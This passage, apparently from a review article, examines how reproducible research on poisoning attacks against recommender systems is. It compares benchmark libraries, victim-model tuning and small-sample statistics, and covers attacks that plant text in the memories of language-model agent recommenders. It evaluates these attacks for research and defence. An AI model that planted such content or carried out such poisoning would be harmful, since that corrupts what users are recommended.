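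Their other surrogate, the neural network ItemAE, has a non-zero first term, so they could drop the second term. Doing so weakened the attack, but going back through every step did not give the strongest attack either, perhaps because a little noise helps the search escape poor solutions.

On real data, omitting the term understated the danger in some tests and made little difference in others. In the Gowalla transfer experiment, accounts prepared with 10% of the steps on matrix factorisation did more damage to most victims than accounts prepared by the older method. The two methods also train the surrogate differently, so the missing term may not explain the whole gap. With ItemAE, adding 10% of the steps brought no benefit against most victims.

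### What the attack libraries standardise

Wang and colleagues built the RecAD library because papers on attacks use differently prepared datasets and different settings, and often come without public code. RecAD supplies seven datasets and default settings for every model. It passes the attack's fake data through an optional detector and then trains the recommender, and it controls how much of the genuine data the attacker sees.

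*Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents ARLib, a library of 15 attacks with common code for data, recommenders and evaluation. Cheng and colleagues objected that RecAD mainly covers attacks on ratings, and that ARLib converts attacks designed for ratings into attacks on implicit feedback, which may put those attacks at a disadvantage. Their own library, ShillingREC, handles ratings and implicit feedback separately and saves each poisoned dataset so that later runs can use the same fake accounts.

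Researchers seem to have been slow to adopt these libraries. In April 2024, RecAD had 21 stars on GitHub and ARLib had 74, compared with about 3,200 for RecBole, a general library for recommender research.

The table shows part of RecAD's comparison of attacks. The first four attacks follow fixed rules for filling in fake profiles, and the other four learn the profiles.

| Attack | Genuine data the attacker sees | MovieLens, top 50 | Yelp, top 50 | Amazon games, top 10 | Amazon games, top 50 |
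|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.97% | 3.75% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Random | All | 2.28% | 2.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Segment | All | 2.88% | 1.53% | 3.97% | 6.75% |
| Bandwagon | All | 2.67% | 2.57% | 0.50% | 5.23% |
| Average | All | 1.67% | 1.69% | 0.85% | 4.63% |
| WGAN | All | 1.49% | 2.54% | 16.46% | 20.43% |
| RevAdv | 20% | 4.59% | 4.65% | 4.41% | 42.78% |
| AUSH | 20% | 4.34% | 3.93% | 5.83% | 43.92% |
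| Leg-UP | 20% | 2.83% | 1.62% | 18.47% | 22.86% |

On both MovieLens and Yelp, six of the eight push attacks made the target less visible in the top 50 than it was without an attack. On the Amazon data, every attack except the random one worked. Wang and colleagues write that RevAdv and AUSH did best on every measure and dataset, but on the Amazon data, Leg-UP and WGAN did far better than both in the top ten.

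The comparison is also uneven because the attackers had different amounts of data. RevAdv and Leg-UP generally did better when Wang and colleagues gave them more data, so RevAdv's lead on MovieLens and Yelp might have been larger if all the attackers had had the same amount. The paper also lists WGAN with full knowledge in the comparison of attacks but with 20% of the data in the comparison of detectors.

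RecAD evaluates detectors by counting correctly classified accounts and, separately, by measuring the target's exposure after the flagged accounts are removed. Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report both, because a detector can do well on one and poorly on the other. When a detector called PCASelectUser filtered the MovieLens data, the target of the WGAN attack became more visible. The detector's F1 score for genuine accounts was 0.97, but it caught only 5.7% of WGAN's fake accounts, and five out of six accounts it flagged were genuine.

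Wang and colleagues suggest that the fake accounts may have been indistinguishable from real ones. That would explain why the detector did not help, but not why exposure rose. The loss of genuine users or chance differences between training runs might explain the rise.

Some figures in the detector comparison cannot be right. For the FAP detector against the random attack, it reports a precision of 0.920, a recall of 0.647 and an F1 of 0.967 on fake accounts. F1 always lies between precision and recall, and these values give an F1 of 0.76. Shared code lets other people rerun the test, though it does not prevent such errors.

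ShillingREC's benchmark varies the recommender as well as the attack. The table gives target hit ratios at 50 for MovieLens-1M and for CiaoDVD, a smaller set of film reviews. NeuMF is a version of the neural recommender NCF, and SGL adds a self-supervised training signal to a graph-based model.

| Victim model | MovieLens, no attack | AUSH | RevAdv | CiaoDVD, no attack | AUSH | RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
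| Matrix factorisation | 0.8% | 44.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| NeuMF | 1.6% | 5.8% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 98.9% | 73.8% |
| LightGCN | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 69.1% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 41.3% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that SGL is more robust than the other recommenders. It resisted AUSH well, but under RevAdv at least one other model was less affected on each of their three datasets. They also conclude that attacks tend to work better on small datasets. Most of the results in the table fit this, but the datasets also differ in ways other than size.

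On rating data, the benchmark uses a different measure, the average error of the predicted ratings. These tests have a third as many targets as fake users, which on MovieLens-1M comes to about 400 of 3,706 films. The average error rose from 0.69 to at most 0.71 stars, which doesn't show whether the attacks promoted any of the 400 films.

Results from a shared library are comparable only when researchers use the same settings. Said and Bellogín point out that differences in configuration, data preparation and default values can produce substantially different results even within one framework. The RecAD and ARLib papers also leave recommenders built on language models largely to future research.

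### Were the recommenders tuned equally?

If a researcher tunes one recommender and runs another with default settings, a difference in their hit ratios under attack may come from the tuning. Said and Bellogín cite earlier work in which too little tuning led to misleading conclusions about progress in accuracy, and the same could happen in comparisons of robustness.

Tang and colleagues document the tuning of their victim models best. They searched for settings only until each model reached a reasonable accuracy, but they reported that accuracy. Without an attack, five of the six models had a recall at 50 between 28.6% and 29.1%, while the method based on item neighbours had 21.9%. Popular targets also gained most on that method, so its vulnerability could come from the type of model, a poor fit to the data, or both.

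The libraries' benchmarks don't allow such a check. RecAD uses stored default settings, and neither its paper nor ShillingREC's describes tuning the victim models. In ShillingREC's rating tests under the AUSH attack, LightGCN's average error on CiaoDVD was 1.04 stars and NeuMF's was 0.75. Cheng and colleagues report the error without an attack only for NeuMF, so LightGCN may have been that inaccurate before the attack.

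Another of their results suggests a poorly fitted model. A random attack on CiaoDVD put the target in NeuMF's top 50 for 98.9% of users but in the top ten for none. The target's NDCG implies that its average weight was about that of an item ranked 42nd. A recommender that ranks one item in the forties for nearly every user probably personalises its lists very little.

A fair comparison would try the same number of settings for every recommender and select among them by accuracy on clean data. Repeating the search after the attack is a separate test that is closer to practice, because a real platform would tune on poisoned data without knowing it.

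### Four users against one

Yang and colleagues used only about 100 users per dataset in *Get the Agents Drunk*. On the musical instruments dataset, AgentCF ranked the target item first for 4.12% of users without an attack and for 1.03% after an older attack that inserts punctuation into the item's description. They report that all the older attacks did worse than no attack on this dataset, and suggest that unsuitable descriptions disrupt the agents' memories.

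The rates match four and one out of 97 users, although the sample had 98. The rates for the other two datasets also match a total one user smaller than the sample, perhaps because the test excluded a user who had already bought the target item.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a rate p among n users, Wilson's formula, which suits small counts, is

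(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 1.6% to 10.1% for four users and 0.2% to 5.6% for one. The ranges overlap widely, so the true rates could easily be equal.

Overlap between the confidence intervals is not enough to judge whether an attack had an effect, because the same users were measured before and after it. A paired test accounts for this by looking only at users whose result changed. The invented example below shows two ways an attack could raise the number of hits from 20 to 30 out of 100 users.

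| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a hit before and after | 20 | 5 |
| Users who gained the target | 10 | 25 |
| Users who lost it | 0 | 15 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the attack did nothing | 0.2% | 15% |

If the attack did nothing, each user whose result changed would be as likely to lose the target as to gain it. Ten gains and no losses would then be very unusual, but 25 gains and 15 losses would not. The separate confidence intervals don't show this difference because they are the same in both cases (13% to 29% before the attack and 22% to 40% after it).

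For the musical instruments, if the one remaining user was among the original four, three users lost the target and nobody gained it. Otherwise, four lost it and one gained it. A split this uneven would occur by chance 25% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second, so neither is good evidence that the punctuation attack backfired. All six older attacks put the target first for fewer than four users, but they are all compared with the same clean run. If that run had given one hit instead of four, none of the six would have appeared to reduce hits.

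Yang and colleagues' own attack raised the count from four to 22. Under every possible pairing, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, so 97 users were enough for the main result.

That conclusion still covers only one target item and one run, because a paired test over users accounts only for the choice of users. The main experiments use a single random seed, and the decimals suggest one target per dataset, although a separate test tries other targets. If differences between targets, runs and users are independent, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

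√(σ_T² / T + σ_S² / S + σ_U² / U)

Here T, S and U are the numbers of targets, runs and users, and each σ is the standard deviation across the corresponding group. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 percentage points across targets, 3 across runs and 40 across users. With one target, one run and 1,000 users, the standard error is 10.5 points. Increasing the number of users to a million would reduce it only to 10.4, while using 25 targets and five runs with 1,000 users would reduce it to 2.7.

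### Language models inside the experiment

Repeating all of Yang and colleagues' experiments requires three models hosted by OpenAI. The recommender's agents run on gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 polishes the attack text, and o1 rewrites descriptions as a defence. A provider can change the model behind a name or withdraw it, after which even the original code cannot reproduce the experiment. Yang and colleagues give no dated version of gpt-3.5-turbo and promise to release their code after publication. They set the temperature to 0, which reduces randomness in the model's word choice but does not protect against a change of model.

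The surrogate model is a version of Llama 3 with downloadable weights, so other researchers can keep a copy. For a hosted model, the best substitute for a copy is a complete record of the prompts, memories and rankings. With that record, other researchers can check the counts, but they cannot try a new attack on the same system. If they repeat the experiment on a newer model and get a different rate, the original result may still have been correct.

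Results also vary with the prompt. Yang and colleagues' three recommenders differ mainly in what the ranking prompt contains. The table shows how many users had the target ranked first after the attack.

| Data | Current memory only | Plus retrieved older memories | Plus purchase history |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | 40 of 99 | 31 of 99 | 49 of 99 |
| Office products | 24 of 98 | 18 of 98 | 14 of 98 |
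| Musical instruments | 22 of 97 | 13 of 97 | 14 of 97 |

The attack was stronger on CDs and weaker on the other products when the prompt included the purchase history. Yang and colleagues conclude that the prompt with retrieved memories is the most robust, but on office products the one with purchase history was more robust. These prompts differ in information as well as phrasing. To measure sensitivity to phrasing alone, a researcher would have to write several prompts with the same content and repeat the attack with each.

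Some experiments also use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, as Hu and colleagues did when they counted contaminated memories. If the judge recognises a share s of contaminated memories and wrongly flags a share f of clean ones, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In this invented example, two judges assess the same memories.

| | True contamination | Judge 1 (s = 80%, f = 5%) | Judge 2 (s = 95%, f = 15%) |
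|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 35% | 47% |
| Defence | 10% | 12.5% | 23% |
| Reduction | 75% | 64% | 51% |

Two papers that used these judges would report different results for the defence even though it worked identically in both. The true rate can be recovered as (measured rate − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of contaminated memories the judge recognises and f is the share of clean memories it wrongly flags, but estimating s and f requires people to label a sample by hand. If the judge recognises 80 of 100 memories that people have confirmed as contaminated, the 95% interval for s still runs from 71% to 87%.

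The judge's error rates can also change with the defence. If a defence leads agents to reword the planted text without removing it, the judge may miss more of it, and the defence will look better than it is. The labelled sample therefore has to include memories from both the defended and the undefended system.

### Few reproducibility papers concern attacks

The RecSys conference has had a reproducibility track since 2020. Said and Bellogín collected all 51 papers the track accepted up to 2025 and analysed the 50 about recommender systems. They classified each paper independently and resolved differences by discussion. They found 26 papers that mainly compare algorithms, 16 that provide data or software, five that check particular experimental setups and three surveys.

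Few of the surveyed papers deal with security. Judging by the titles, only the RecAD paper is about manipulating recommendations, and it provides a library instead of repeating an earlier experiment. One other paper deals with an attack on privacy and one with noisy data. Seventeen papers each repeat a single earlier work, and none of their titles mentions an attack or a defence against one. The survey does not cover the 2026 edition, which includes Hu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers may also have repeated attacks in papers published elsewhere.

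The other 17 papers show what to expect when researchers repeat attacks. Fourteen changed the set of algorithms and eight added datasets. Said and Bellogín found that researchers typically rebuild the main model and then extend the experiment. This can produce useful new results, but if an attack does worse on a new victim model and a new dataset, readers cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the new conditions were harder.

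Even in this track, 29 of the 50 papers do not report how they split the data. In 2022, the track also swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match the wider computing field. For 2026, it requires authors to document their hardware and software environment.

### Standard settings and varied ones

Said and Bellogín conclude that the track has made research more transparent but done little to broaden its methods. Its papers use 186 algorithms, only six of which appear ten or more times, and rely heavily on data from MovieLens, Amazon and Last.fm. Said and Bellogín recommend using less common datasets and other experimental designs.

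RecAD's results support this advice. If MovieLens had been the only dataset, WGAN would have looked like the worst of the eight attacks when measured on the top 50 recommendations. On Amazon games, it came second when measured on the top ten. A single standard also gives developers a reason to tune a defence to one dataset and one budget, while real attackers can choose their own conditions.

Standard settings are still necessary because repeating an experiment exactly is the only way to check the published number. Varying the settings, such as the candidate set size or the eight conditions on Hu and colleagues' list, then tests how widely the finding holds. A team that changes several settings before matching the original result cannot tell an error from a real limit of the attack.

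To resolve the conflicting results for RevAdv, a team could first run each library's own configuration with several seeds to check whether the disagreement exceeds chance variation. It could then transfer settings one at a time from one library to the other, starting with the victim model, then the target items and the attacker's share of the data. If the result flips after a change, that setting is at least part of the cause, although it may matter only in combination with the settings changed before it.
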